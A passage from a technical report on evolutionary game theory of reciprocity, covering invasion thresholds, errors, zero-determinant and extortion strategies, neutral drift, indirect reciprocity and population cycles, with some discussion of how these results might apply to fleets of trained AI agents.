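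Cooperation therefore pays only against partners with r above c/(δb), which is 1/1.8, or 0.556, for the standard numbers. A strategy that always cooperates after cooperation has r = 1 − q, so it can forgive at most 44% of defections. With q = 1/3, ALLD earns 8 and fails. It earns exactly 10 at q = 4/9, and at q = 1/2 it earns 11 and enters. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak's general conditions give the same limit, 1 − c/(δb), which rises to 1 − c/b when the game never ends. For b = 2 and c = 1:

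| Expected rounds | TFT share needed to enter ALLD | Reciprocity needed to deter defectors | Most forgiveness possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.75 | 25% |
| 5 | 25% | 0.625 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.556 | 44% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.505 | 49.5% |
| No end | any | 0.5 | 50% |

An agent tuned to forgive 47% of defections would be safe in long relationships and open to defectors in ten-round ones.

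GPT-4o's cooperation rates in the sequential dilemma of the previous section give it an r of 0.96. If it kept those rates in a repeated game, defectors could not invade it. The Utilitarian Gemma model has an r near zero, so defectors could invade it at any game length.

High reciprocity does not protect an agent from every mutant, though. In the earlier example with p = 0.95 and q = 0.30, r = 0.65 and each extra act of cooperation with the agent is worth 0.17, so ALLD cannot invade. But the agent sometimes defects on cooperators and forgoes that 0.17 each time, so an ALLC mutant earns more than the residents and can enter. To keep out both mutants, a cooperative reactive strategy needs p = 1 as well as enough reciprocity.

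A strategy exactly at the threshold is an *equalizer*, meaning that partners earn the same against it whatever they do. Lesigang and colleagues tested how easily random mutants replace different kinds of equilibrium strategy in a population of 100. They used a donation game with an added moderate option, which has a smaller cost and a smaller benefit than full cooperation. Mutants replaced equalizers more often than any other kind. That makes sense, because no mutant is at a disadvantage against an equalizer while the mutant is rare.

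### What mistakes change

So far, agents have always made the move their strategy prescribes. Suppose instead that each move is flipped 1% of the time. After one mistaken defection, two TFT agents take turns retaliating until another mistake either ends the sequence or turns it into mutual defection. TFT now cooperates with probability 0.99 after cooperation and 0.01 after defection, so the self-play formula q/(1 − r) gives a long-run cooperation rate of 50%. With a smaller error rate, cooperation would still fall to 50%, but more slowly. In a ten-round game the agents still cooperate about 92% of the time, because most games end before mistakes reduce cooperation much.

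GTFT recovers from mistakes by forgiving. With q = 1/3, a mistake sets off two retaliations on average, and long-run cooperation is about 97%. Win-stay lose-shift recovers faster. After a mistaken defection, the agent that defected has scored 2 and repeats its move, while its partner has scored −1 and switches. Both then defect, score 0, and switch back to cooperating.

The drawback of win-stay lose-shift is that it keeps offering cooperation to a permanent defector, in every second round. Without mistakes, ALLD earns b/(1 − δ²) against it, and residents earn (b − c)/(1 − δ). The defector does worse only if

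$$\delta > \frac{c}{b-c}.$$

At the standard payoffs of b = 2 and c = 1, δ would have to exceed 1, so win-stay lose-shift never resists ALLD. In the ten-round game, the defector earns 10.53 while the residents earn 10. If b is 3 instead, any δ above one half is enough.

Mistakes also break ties, because they make agents show how they respond to defections that would otherwise never happen. The table below gives expected totals over ten rounds, with 1% errors, for a lone mutant and for the residents among themselves:

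| Residents | Residents earn | ALLC mutant earns | ALLD mutant earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift, b = 3, no errors | 20 | 20 | 15.8 |
| Win-stay lose-shift, b = 3, with errors | 19.5 | 15.9 | 15.7 |
| TFT, b = 2, no errors | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| TFT, b = 2, with errors | 9.2 | 9.7 | 2.2 |

When players sometimes make mistakes, win-stay lose-shift strictly beats ALLC, which always cooperates. After win-stay lose-shift defects against ALLC by accident, it scores well and keeps defecting. ALLC therefore loses to the win-stay lose-shift residents, which it would tie with if there were no errors. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak cite Boyd (1989) and Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) for the general point that a positive probability of mistakes can prevent invasions that begin with a newcomer tying with the residents.

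With TFT, errors break the tie in favour of ALLC instead. When a TFT agent retaliates after a mistake, it loses more in future cooperation than it saves, so an ALLC mutant, which never retaliates, earns more. Selection therefore favours ALLC, which could spread among TFT agents only by drift if there were no errors. If these were the only two strategies, ALLC would grow to about 87% of the population. Selection also favours ALLC among GTFT agents, but its advantage is tiny, about 0.03 points a game at q = 1/3.

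Against any reactive resident, one more act of cooperation has the same value whatever has just happened, so the best reply is either to always cooperate or to always defect. Reciprocating is never strictly best. Win-stay lose-shift avoids this because it also responds to its own last move.

The available strategies therefore matter. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reports that when agents can use only deterministic reactive strategies, any nonzero error rate removes the advantage repetition gives cooperation. The advantage survives low error rates when deterministic strategies also use an agent's own last move. A language model with a record of both players' moves has the information it needs for the second kind of strategy, but measuring only the two probabilities p and q would not show whether it uses that information.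 A developer would have to measure what the model does after each of the four combinations of the players' last moves, including those in which the model itself defected.

### Securing cooperation or never losing

Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak divide many of the well-known strategies into partners and rivals. A *partner* earns the mutual-cooperation payoff with a copy of itself, and no opponent can earn more than that against it. An opponent that pushes a partner's payoff below that level also ends up below it. A *rival* never earns less than its opponent. Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had earlier described partners as "good strategies" and worked out which strategies qualify.

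In a game with a finite expected length, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival, because a partner never defects first and a rival never cooperates first. TFT is a partner in the ten-round game but not a rival, since ALLD beats it by 2 to −1. If the game never ends, the first round stops mattering and TFT is also a rival, though *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) notes that this holds only if players make no mistakes.

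Rivals attracted new interest after Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average payoffs. They proved it with determinants, and so these are called *zero-determinant* strategies. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak give a simpler argument. Over a long game, an agent must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back:

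$$(1-p_{CC})v_{CC}+(1-p_{CD})v_{CD}=p_{DC}v_{DC}+p_{DD}v_{DD}.$$

Here v is the share of rounds with each outcome, with the agent's own move written first, and p is its probability of cooperating next. The agent can choose its four probabilities so that $p_{CC}-1$, $p_{CD}-1$, $p_{DC}$ and $p_{DD}$ each equal α times its own payoff from that outcome, plus β times its partner's, plus a constant γ. The equation then becomes

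$$\alpha\,\pi_{\text{own}}+\beta\,\pi_{\text{partner}}+\gamma=0,$$

whatever the partner does.

An *extortioner* uses this to earn a fixed multiple of its partner's gain over mutual defection. In the endless donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, an agent with p = 5/7 and q = 0 always earns three times what its partner earns. A partner that always cooperates gets 3/7 a round, and the extortioner gets 9/7. The partner still does best by cooperating, since defecting would earn it nothing.

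Extortion fails in a population because extortioners do badly against each other. Two of them with q = 0 and p below 1 soon stop cooperating and never start again, so both average 0. An ALLC mutant among them earns 3/7 a round and can invade. Extortioners can also invade a population of ALLC, where they earn 9/7 against the residents' 1. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) shows that the two then coexist, and with these payoffs extortioners make up 40% of the mixture. But TFT can invade that mixture, and extortion is not part of any Nash equilibrium among the five strategies the paper compares.

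In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) show that a strategy can win its matches against another and still be displaced by it. In their example, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection; when only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Their zero-determinant strategy held every opponent to 2 points a round and earned about 2.45 against win-stay lose-shift. But it also held copies of itself to 2, while win-stay lose-shift earned 3 with its own copies. Win-stay lose-shift took over from every starting mixture they tried.

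Some zero-determinant strategies are generous instead. They cooperate fully with a cooperative partner and accept the larger share of the loss when cooperation fails. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) examines which of them are *robust*, meaning that no mutant has a better chance of taking over a population of N agents than the 1/N chance of a neutral mutant. Under weak selection in a population of 100, a generous strategy is robust only if its partner's loss is at least about 51% of its own.

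GTFT belongs to this family. For b = 2 and c = 1, the condition limits its forgiveness to about 20%, far below the 50% limit for deterring a lone defector in an endless game. The limit is stricter because it accounts for mutants that defect against residents but cooperate with each other. Against plain ALLD players, which earn nothing when they meet each other, the same weak-selection calculation allows about 40% forgiveness.

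Such mutants are plausible. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, simulated takeovers between all pairs of 164 strategies in populations of 2 to 14. The strategies that best resisted invasion used a *handshake*, a fixed opening by which copies recognise each other. One of them cooperates twice, defects once, and then keeps cooperating only with a partner that opened the same way. The handshake emerged without being programmed when the researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to search for strategies that do well in such populations.

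Rivals do much better in very small populations. With only two agents, whichever scores higher is more likely to take over, and their combined score doesn't matter. In Knight and colleagues' simulations, ALLD ranked second of the 164 strategies at N = 2, but it was not among the top 16 invaders in the larger populations they list. An operator who promotes agents by head-to-head wins would probably recreate the two-agent case and select for rivals, even in a large fleet. Ranking agents by their total score across many partners would not have this effect.

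### Many mutants at once, and residents that learn

The invasion test assumes that mutants arrive one at a time and stay rare until selection acts on them. A software update can break that assumption by changing many agents at once. If a faulty update turns 40% of a fleet of GTFT agents with q = 1/3 into defectors, their share is above the one-third threshold and they will keep spreading, even though the fleet would have repelled a single defector.

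A steady supply of different mutants can also help cooperation. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) simulated donation games in which the cost was close to the benefit. When the cost is 95% of the benefit, for example, the limit on forgiveness is only 5%. Small populations swung between cooperation and defection in these games, but populations of 1,000 under strong selection cooperated nearly all the time when between 0.5% and 5% of strategy updates were random. Nowak attributes this to the coexistence of many different strategies, which slows the slide of reciprocators into leniency. In populations of 100, more mutation shortened the cooperative periods. A test with one resident and one mutant cannot detect either effect.

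The other assumption is that residents keep their strategy while the mutant plays against them. Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with a fixed strategy against a partner that kept adjusting its own to raise its score. With an extortion factor of 5 and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the learner was cooperating fully by the end of all ten runs they show. It earned 1.59 a round, while the extortioner earned 3.94.

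Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found a similar result for two separate populations that play only against each other. When one population evolved much more slowly, it came to extort the faster one and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. In a single population, having to play each other holds extortioners back, but in this setup they never meet. A company's slowly updated agent that deals only with customers' fast-learning agents would be in the same position as the slower population.

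## Neutral drift and invasion in two steps

A population of TFT agents repels any lone defector, but it can lose that ability without anyone defecting. While everyone cooperates, being ready to retaliate gives TFT agents no advantage over ALLC mutants, so the mutants can spread by drift.

The number of ALLC agents matters as soon as a defector appears. Suppose ALLC has a share x of the population and TFT has the rest. A lone ALLD agent earns 20 from an ALLC partner and 2 from a TFT partner, so on average it earns

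$$20x + 2(1-x) = 2 + 18x.$$

The cooperators still earn 10, so the defector does better than they do once x exceeds 4/9.

In a population of 100, ALLC needs 45 copies to pass that threshold. A single mutant's descendants reach 45 with probability 1/45. A neutral strategy is as likely to gain a copy as to lose one, so its expected number of copies stays at 1. If we stop the process when the strategy reaches either 0 or 45 copies, the expected number is 45 times the probability of reaching 45, which must still equal 1.

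Most ALLC mutants therefore die out before reaching 45 copies, but new ones keep arriving. If each mutant's line dies out or reaches 45 copies before the next mutant appears, the chance that at least one of m mutants reaches 45 copies is $1-(44/45)^m$. This passes 50% at the 31st mutant and 99% at the 205th. If one new copy in a thousand is an ALLC mutant, the average wait is about 45,000 replacements, or 450 turnovers of the whole population. After reaching 45 copies, ALLC spends another 3,600 replacements on average at or above that number before one of the two strategies disappears. If one new copy in a thousand is a defector, a defector will often appear during that time.

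ALLD is far less likely to take over a TFT population directly than by way of ALLC. With fitness $e^{w\pi}$ and w = 0.05, a lone ALLD mutant takes over a population of 100 TFT agents about once in a billion attempts. An ALLC mutant takes over the same population with probability 1/100, and an ALLD mutant then takes over the ALLC population with probability of about 40%.

The 4/9 threshold is only the point at which defectors start to spread. As they do, they take more from ALLC agents than from TFT agents, so ALLC shrinks and the defectors' income shrinks with it. If z is the share of TFT and d the share of ALLD, the replicator equation gives

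$$\dot z = z\,d\,(9z-1).$$

TFT therefore grows whenever its share is above 1/9, and in a very large population defectors win only if drift has pushed ALLC above 8/9. If ALLC starts at 60%, a few defectors multiply to about 12% of the population and then die out, leaving ALLC at about 26%. A failed invasion reverses some of the drift. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, found the same effect in a game where agents can leave their partners. It was stronger when residents punished defectors by leaving them, because the residents then mostly played with one another. Drift can still push ALLC past the stricter 8/9 threshold. If no defector interrupts it, an ALLC mutant's lineage reaches 89 copies with probability 1/89.

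### A way out of every equilibrium

The political scientist Robert Axelrod had argued in the early 1980s that reciprocal strategies are evolutionarily stable. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, replied that no pure strategy (one that never randomises) is stable if the future matters enough. Their argument introduces two mutants at once. One is tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row and ties with TFT. The other is suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies. TFT and suspicious tit-for-tat take turns exploiting each other, and with the standard numbers TFT earns 4.2 from the match. Tit-for-two-tats earns 8 against the same opponent because it doesn't retaliate against the opening defection. A small, steady supply of suspicious mutants is therefore enough to give tit-for-two-tats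 an advantage over TFT.

The lack of an evolutionarily stable strategy would matter little in practice if neutral mutants only ever led to strategies that were just as cooperative and just as safe. van Veelen (2010), in *But Some Neutrally Stable Strategies are More Neutrally Stable than Others*, proposed a condition that separates harmless drift from dangerous drift. In the notation of the first section, a mutant m is neutral to s if u(m, s) = u(s, s) and u(m, m) = u(s, m). It is advantageous if u(m, s) > u(s, s), or if u(m, s) = u(s, s) and u(m, m) > u(s, m). A strategy is *robust against indirect invasions* if no advantageous mutant can enter it, or enter any strategy reached from it through a chain of mutants, each neutral to the one before. Van Veelen proved that such a strategy and all the neutral mutants reachable from it form a set to which the replicator equation returns the population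 after any small disturbance. Drift could then move the population within the set but not out of it.

García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be invaded in two steps when the continuation probability is high enough. Along this "stepping stone path", a neutral mutant drifts in and gives a second mutant an advantage. The theorem also covers equilibria that mix finitely many strategies.

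The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a single resident strategy. Suppose first that residents cooperate with one another in at least some rounds. An agent could save c by defecting in one of those rounds, so the strategy can only be an equilibrium if residents would respond in a way that lowers the defector's later payoff by more than c. In equilibrium nobody defects out of turn, so this response never happens. Now take a mutant that makes the same moves as residents make with one another, whatever its partner does. If the resident is TFT, this mutant is ALLC. The mutant earns the same as a resident in every match, so it is neutral and takes over a population of N with probability 1/N. ALLD can then invade, because it saves c in every cooperative round and the mutants don't respond to its defections.

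In the other case the residents always defect (ALLD). The neutral mutant, such as suspicious tit-for-tat, would cooperate if its partner did so first, but no one does. The second mutant does cooperate first. García and van Veelen use a version of tit-for-tat that cooperates for two rounds before it starts copying its partner. With the standard numbers, it earns 8 from a suspicious partner and loses 1.9 to an ALLD partner, while the residents earn 0 with one another, so it can invade once suspicious tit-for-tat makes up about 19% of the population. In a population of 100 that is 20 copies, and the descendants of a single mutant reach that number with probability 1/20.

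So drift can end universal defection as well as cooperation, and with these particular strategies it doesn't have to go as far to end defection. Which state lasts longer also depends on how often each of the necessary mutants appears.

A path that exists in theory might be so rare among all possible strategies that no population would find it. García and van Veelen tested this by simulating agents whose strategies were finite automata. An automaton is a list of states, each with a move and a rule for which state comes next after the partner cooperates or defects. ALLC and ALLD need one state, and TFT needs two. The researchers set no limit on the number of states, and such automata can approximate any deterministic strategy as closely as one likes. Mutations added or deleted a state, changed a move, or redirected a transition. In each generation, the agents played in random pairs and left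 offspring in proportion to their payoffs.

In simulations, large populations spent nearly all their time at Nash equilibria and moved repeatedly between cooperative and uncooperative ones. The researchers recorded which strategies made up at least 90% of the population and checked how each departure from an equilibrium began. Indirect invasions, which start with neutral mutants, made up more than 80% of departures in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

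Population size has this effect because a lone defector's chance of taking over a TFT population falls exponentially as the population grows, while a neutral mutant's chance falls only as 1/N. A population ten times as large also produces ten times as many neutral mutants per turnover, which exactly offsets each one's smaller chance. Enlarging a fleet therefore greatly increases its protection against direct invasion but adds very little against drift.

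### When complicated strategies cost more

In these models, staying ready to retaliate does not lower an agent's payoff. *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and Garcia, 2012) instead subtracts a small amount k per state from each automaton's average payoff per round. In a cooperative population, ALLC behaves the same as TFT but has one state fewer, so selection favours it and it no longer has to spread by drift.

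No equilibrium strategy can have a state that goes unused when it plays its own copies, which rules out any strategy with a state used only for punishment. Cooperation is still possible if the punishment states are also used in normal play. With b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, one such strategy defects twice, then cooperates, and starts again if its partner defects. Its opening defections are also its punishment, so it uses every state. However, the opening lowers its expected total payoff to 8.1, and the strategy is still open to indirect invasion. A mutant that changes one transition, so that it keeps cooperating after a defection, has the same number of states and earns the same as the residents until ALLD appears.

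ALLD gains from the same charge. Without it, suspicious tit-for-tat can drift into a population of defectors. With it, every mutant that always defects against its own copies carries extra states to no purpose and shrinks. A mutant that does cooperate with its copies has to start from a large enough share, which van Veelen and Garcia show is at least

$$\frac{(1/\delta-1)\,c}{b-c}.$$

For the standard numbers, this is 1/9, the same share that TFT needed in the previous section. ALLD therefore has a *uniform invasion barrier*, a single threshold share below which it repels every mutant, but no cooperative strategy has one.

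Cooperation can still survive a small fitness penalty for complexity in finite populations, because a mutant with a tiny disadvantage drifts almost as freely as a neutral one. In a population of 100, a constant 1% fitness disadvantage lowers a mutant's chance of taking over from 1% to about 0.6%. In a population of 1,000, it lowers the chance from one in a thousand to less than one in two million. In the simulations, cooperation likewise rose towards its penalty-free level as the penalty fell from 0.1 to 0.001, and at a fixed penalty it was lower in larger populations. The published version, *In and out of equilibrium II* (2019), concludes that average cooperation can lie anywhere between zero and the penalty-free level, depending on the penalty and the population size.

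### Mistakes keep retaliation in use

The theorem assumes that agents never make mistakes. Mistakes break ties, as the previous section showed, so a mutant that cannot retaliate no longer earns exactly what residents earn. Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. ALLD meets this condition, but TFT does not, because when a copy of itself defects by accident, it would earn more by forgiving than by retaliating.

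Win-stay lose-shift does better when b = 3. As the previous section showed, with 1% errors an ALLC mutant earns 15.9 while win-stay lose-shift earns 19.5, so selection removes a mutant that could otherwise have spread by drift. This protection weakens as mistakes become rarer. At one mistake in 10,000 moves, the mutant's disadvantage shrinks from 3.6 points to about 0.05. In a population of 100 with w = 0.05, its chance of taking over is then about 0.9%, compared with 1% for an exact tie. Graser and colleagues make the general point that vanishingly small error rates have almost no effect on which strategies evolve.

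Mistakes also trigger some responses more often than others. If accidental defections happen once in a hundred moves, a partner makes three in a row about once in a million. A strategy that forgives two defections and punishes the third will therefore hardly ever punish in a cooperative population, so a mutant that lacks the punishment can drift with almost no selection against it.

Real mutants can also arrive several kinds at a time. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) therefore sets a stricter standard for games with mistakes, requiring a strategy to repel any combination of invaders up to some fixed share of the population. This would cover a lenient mutant and a defector arriving together.

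### Private opinions and shared ones

In all these games an agent responds only to what its partner did to it. It could also respond to the partner's reputation, which reflects what the partner did to others, but reputation alone does not stop drift. In *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping* (2022), agents judge others by the reputation of their group. Any two fully cooperative strategies always cooperate with each other and can replace one another by drift, so long periods of cooperation slowly erode.

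Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, found that the outcome depends on whether agents agree about reputations. In each round of their model, a random agent, the donor, decides whether to give up c so that another agent, the recipient, gains b. Each agent has its own opinion of every other agent, either good or bad, and under a cooperative norm it helps those it considers good. Observers then judge the donor by what it did and by their own opinion of the recipient. Under a norm called Stern Judging, a donor earns a good reputation by helping a good recipient or refusing to help a bad one, and a bad reputation otherwise.

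Suppose only one random agent observes each decision, so that opinions are statistically independent. A donor's opinion of a recipient then carries no information about the observer's opinion. To everyone else, a donor that chooses carefully whom to help looks the same as one that helps at random equally often. Random helpers can therefore drift in, however many of them there already are. A mutant that helps with frequency p earns

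$$(bP_b - c)\,p + bP_0,$$

where $P_b$ measures how much more help it receives from residents by giving more, and $P_0$ does not depend on the mutant. This has the same form as the payoff against reactive residents in the previous section, so the best reply is again to help everyone or nobody.

Agreement changes this. Let $h_G$ be the chance that one agent thinks well of a third, given that another agent does. For Stern Judging with b = 2, c = 1 and 2% of judgements mistaken, Murase and Hilbe's equations give the following:

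| Opinions | $h_G$ | How often residents help | Best way for a mutant to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 50% | help nobody |
| Partly shared | 76% | 67% | threshold above which helping only the good is best |
| Fully shared | 100% | 98% | help only the good |

With fully shared opinions, a mutant that helps everyone earns about 6% less than the residents, because it damages its own reputation each time it helps an agent in bad standing. This lenient mutant could drift into a TFT population without such a disadvantage. Gossip can also produce enough agreement, but in this example it has to reduce disagreement by about 27% from the level independent opinions would produce.

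A more forgiving norm, Simple Standing, also lets donors help bad recipients without losing their good reputation. When everyone observes the same acts but judges them privately, this norm is stable only if b/c is between about 1 and 2. At higher ratios, helping everyone yields a higher payoff than discriminating, so leniency spreads by selection. Murase and Hilbe considered only mutants that act differently, and note that one that judges differently might still invade.

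*Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) shows that a plain public count of past defections can sustain cooperation in some games. Agents cooperate only while both partners' counts are below a limit K. Following this rule can be strictly optimal, and the population then resists a small group with any other limit, including zero, which amounts to ALLD. The proof requires the gain from defecting on a cooperator to be sufficiently smaller than the loss from cooperating with a defector. In the donation game both equal c, so the result does not apply there.

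### What could drift in a trained network

The results above are proofs and simulations about simple strategies, so applying the theory to a trained network is an inference. The closest counterpart to an unused punishment is conditional behaviour that training never triggers. If a model trains only with partners that cooperate, its reward is the same whether or not it would retaliate against a defection.

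For a policy with separate parameters for each situation, the expected payoff gradient in a situation is proportional to how often that situation occurs. If defections never occur, the gradient is zero and the response to them doesn't change. A neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so an update made for other reasons can change its response to a defection. This change can be systematic. A model rewarded thousands of times for cooperating with cooperators may come to cooperate more in general, including after a defection, which would move it from TFT towards ALLC.

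Two results from earlier in the report fit this account. Tennant and colleagues' Deontological model mostly defected after its opponent defected, although its reward there was the same for either move, so something else must have determined its response. In the Nemotron-Cascade models that Liu and colleagues followed, cooperation rose by 17 points during training on obeying constraints, even though that training had nothing to do with cooperation. Neither experiment tested whether such a change later let defectors in.

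The numbers from the population model do not carry over directly to AI agents. In a population of 100 separate agents, a lenient mutant has to spread from one copy to 45, and it usually fails. If all 100 agents run on the same weights, a single update can make them all lenient at once. The model fits a fleet better if its operators fine-tune agents separately and copy the ones that do well. Training could also conceivably have a counterpart to complexity costs, since some methods penalise large weights and could gradually remove a response that no longer increases reward.

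Defections that developers add to the training episodes could keep retaliation in use, much as mistakes do in the theory, but the effect would depend on the kind of defection. Against a partner that always defects, a model saves c in every round by retaliating, so training on its own payoff rewards retaliation. Against a TFT partner that has defected once by accident, the model earns more by forgiving, as long as δb exceeds c. Training only on such isolated accidents could therefore produce the same lenient model that drift would have.

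## Population cycles and the long-run share of cooperation

Drift can end universal defection as well as cooperation, so neither lasts forever. Over a long enough period, the important measure is the share of time the population spends in each.

### One turn of the cycle

In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak studied a finite population in which each agent plays one of three strategies, ALLD, TFT or ALLC. Agents reproduce according to their payoffs, and a copy occasionally mutates into one of the other two strategies. The outcome depends on the population size, the number of rounds, the strength of selection and the mutation rate. The example below uses the standard numbers (b = 2, c = 1 and ten expected rounds), 100 agents, and fitness $e^{w\pi}$ with w = 0.05.

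Suppose everyone defects. A TFT mutant loses 1 point to each defector it meets, and selection favours TFT only once it has 13 copies. Most TFT mutants die out before that, but about one in 40 takes over, which is two and a half times the rate for a neutral mutant. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* shows that, in large populations under weak selection, a mutant that does badly while rare is still more likely than a neutral mutant to take over if selection starts to favour it before it reaches a third of the population. With b = 2 and c = 1, TFT meets this condition in any game that lasts more than four rounds on average.

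In the rest of the cycle, as described in the previous section, one ALLC mutant in 100 replaces TFT by drift, and ALLD then replaces ALLC in about 40% of attempts.

Although always defecting (ALLD) is the only strict equilibrium, the population keeps leaving it. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak found that the population can spend almost all its time at tit-for-tat (TFT).

### Reducing the population to three states

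If mutations are rare enough, each mutant's descendants die out or take over before the next mutant appears, so the population spends almost all its time with everyone playing the same strategy. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that each strategy's long-run share then depends only on the jumps between these uniform states. The probability of a jump from "all play i" to "all play j" is the chance that a j mutant appears multiplied by the chance that it takes over. They proved this by tracking the process only when the population was uniform and showing that this shorter record gives the same long-run shares as the full one.

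With three strategies, the calculation takes a few lines. Suppose that 100 agents produce each kind of mutant equally often, and that the chances of takeover are as follows:

- A TFT mutant takes over from ALLD with probability 0.05.
- An ALLD mutant takes over from ALLC with probability 0.6.
- ALLC and TFT mutants each take over from the other with probability 0.01, the neutral value.
- All other takeovers have probability zero.

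In the long run, the population must enter each state as often as it leaves it. Let $x_D$, $x_T$ and $x_C$ be the shares of time at ALLD, TFT and ALLC. The population leaves ALLD only for TFT and enters it only from ALLC, while it leaves ALLC for either of the others and enters it only from TFT. This gives

$$0.05\,x_D = 0.6\,x_C, \qquad (0.6+0.01)\,x_C = 0.01\,x_T.$$

So $x_D = 12x_C$ and $x_T = 61x_C$. Since the shares add up to 1, the population spends about 82% (61/74) of its time at TFT, 16% (12/74) at ALLD and 1% (1/74) at ALLC.

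The population spends so little time in ALLC because fewer than two mutants, on average, are enough to end a period of it. It takes 20 TFT mutants to end a period of defection, and 100 ALLC mutants to end a period of TFT. If each kind of mutant appears once every 1,000 turnovers of the population, a period of TFT lasts about 100,000 turnovers and a period of defection about 20,000.

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

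| Change | TFT | ALLD | ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 16% | 1% |
| TFT takes over from ALLD with probability 0.01 instead of 0.05 | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| ALLD takes over from ALLC with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6 | 82% | 16% | 3% |
| ALLD can also take over directly from TFT, with probability 0.01 | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| ALLC mutants appear among TFT agents twice as often | 70% | 28% | 2% |

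Making ALLC half as vulnerable to defectors has almost no effect, because the population spends so little time there anyway. In general, when defectors cannot take over from TFT directly, the ratio of time at TFT to time at ALLD is

$$\frac{x_T}{x_D} = \rho_{DT}\left(N + \frac{1}{\rho_{CD}}\right),$$

where $\rho_{DT}$ is the chance that a TFT mutant takes over from ALLD, and $\rho_{CD}$ is the chance that an ALLD mutant takes over from ALLC. The second term in the brackets is usually small. The ratio is therefore roughly the chance that TFT enters a population of defectors divided by the neutral chance, 1/N. In the example, TFT is five times as likely as a neutral mutant to enter, and it gets about five times as much time as ALLD.

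Fudenberg and Imhof also show that the relative frequency of different mutations matters even when all are rare (last row of the table). In one of their examples, with three strategies that are each a strict equilibrium, ten agents spend 6% of their time at the second strategy. If agents playing that strategy mutate a hundred times less often than the others, the figure rises to 87%. With 50 agents, the same change leaves it below 1%. A developer who retrains cooperative agents less often than uncooperative ones might benefit from a similar effect, at least in a small fleet.

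*The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* applies this point to ALLC, TFT and ALLD. Models usually make every mutation equally likely, and the paper finds less cooperation under some plausible alternatives.

### Population size and the strength of selection

A larger population has two opposite effects on the cycle. ALLC mutants take longer to drift through a TFT population, which prolongs cooperation. But TFT mutants must also spread further by chance among defectors before selection favours them. With the standard numbers, this takes four copies of TFT in a population of 20, but 113 in a population of 1,000.

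Fudenberg and Imhof (2008) proved in *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations* that if the expected number of rounds stays fixed while the population grows, the share of time the population spends playing ALLD approaches 100%. If the game never ends and nobody makes mistakes, the population instead spends two thirds of its time playing TFT and one third playing win-stay lose-shift when b is more than twice c, and all of its time playing TFT otherwise. Between these extremes, the population consists mostly of conditional cooperators if it is neither too small nor too large and the game lasts long enough. The 2005 paper had stated a similar result without proof.

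The formula above and the fixation probabilities from the first section give the share of time at TFT or ALLC. In the table below, w is 0.05 for ten rounds and 0.005 for 100 rounds, so that the stakes of a whole game stay the same:

| Number of agents | 10 expected rounds | 100 expected rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65% | 73% |
| 100 | 72% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 34% | 94% |
| 10,000 | close to 0% | 97% |

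In ten-round games, cooperation peaks at a moderate population size and collapses in larger populations. But the figures for large populations assume that mutation is extremely rare. A neutral mutant that takes over a population of size N needs about N turnovers to do so, which is 100 million replacements when N is 10,000. For the calculation to hold, new mutants must appear less than once in that many replacements, and few real systems would change so slowly.

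Stronger selection also raises the cooperative share at first and then lowers it. With 100 agents and ten rounds, the share is 67% at w = 0.01, 72% at w = 0.05, 28% at w = 0.5 and 2% at w = 1. Strong selection eliminates TFT mutants before they can reach 13 copies, and it does not stop the drift from TFT to ALLC.

Without selection, the cooperative share would be 67%, because each of the three strategies would dominate the population a third of the time and two of them cooperate with their own copies. The 72% figure is only slightly above that baseline. This example supports García and Traulsen's recommendation to choose an unbiased set of strategies. A simulation that reports a high level of cooperation needs to be compared with the level that mutation alone would produce.

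### Mistakes and additional strategies

In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, a TFT mutant has a 1.3% chance of taking over a population of 100 defectors, slightly better than a neutral mutant. Once TFT is established, mistakes let ALLC spread by selection and not just by drift, as they did in the earlier examples.

In *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) showed how much the outcome depends on which strategies are available in an infinitely repeated game with a small error rate. When the only strategies are always defect (ALLD) and tit-for-tat (TFT), a large population spends all its time at TFT. When always cooperate (ALLC) is added, the population spends all its time at ALLD instead. This happens because ALLC quickly replaces TFT and ALLD quickly replaces ALLC, while the chance that any cooperative mutant takes over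 an ALLD population falls exponentially as the population grows.

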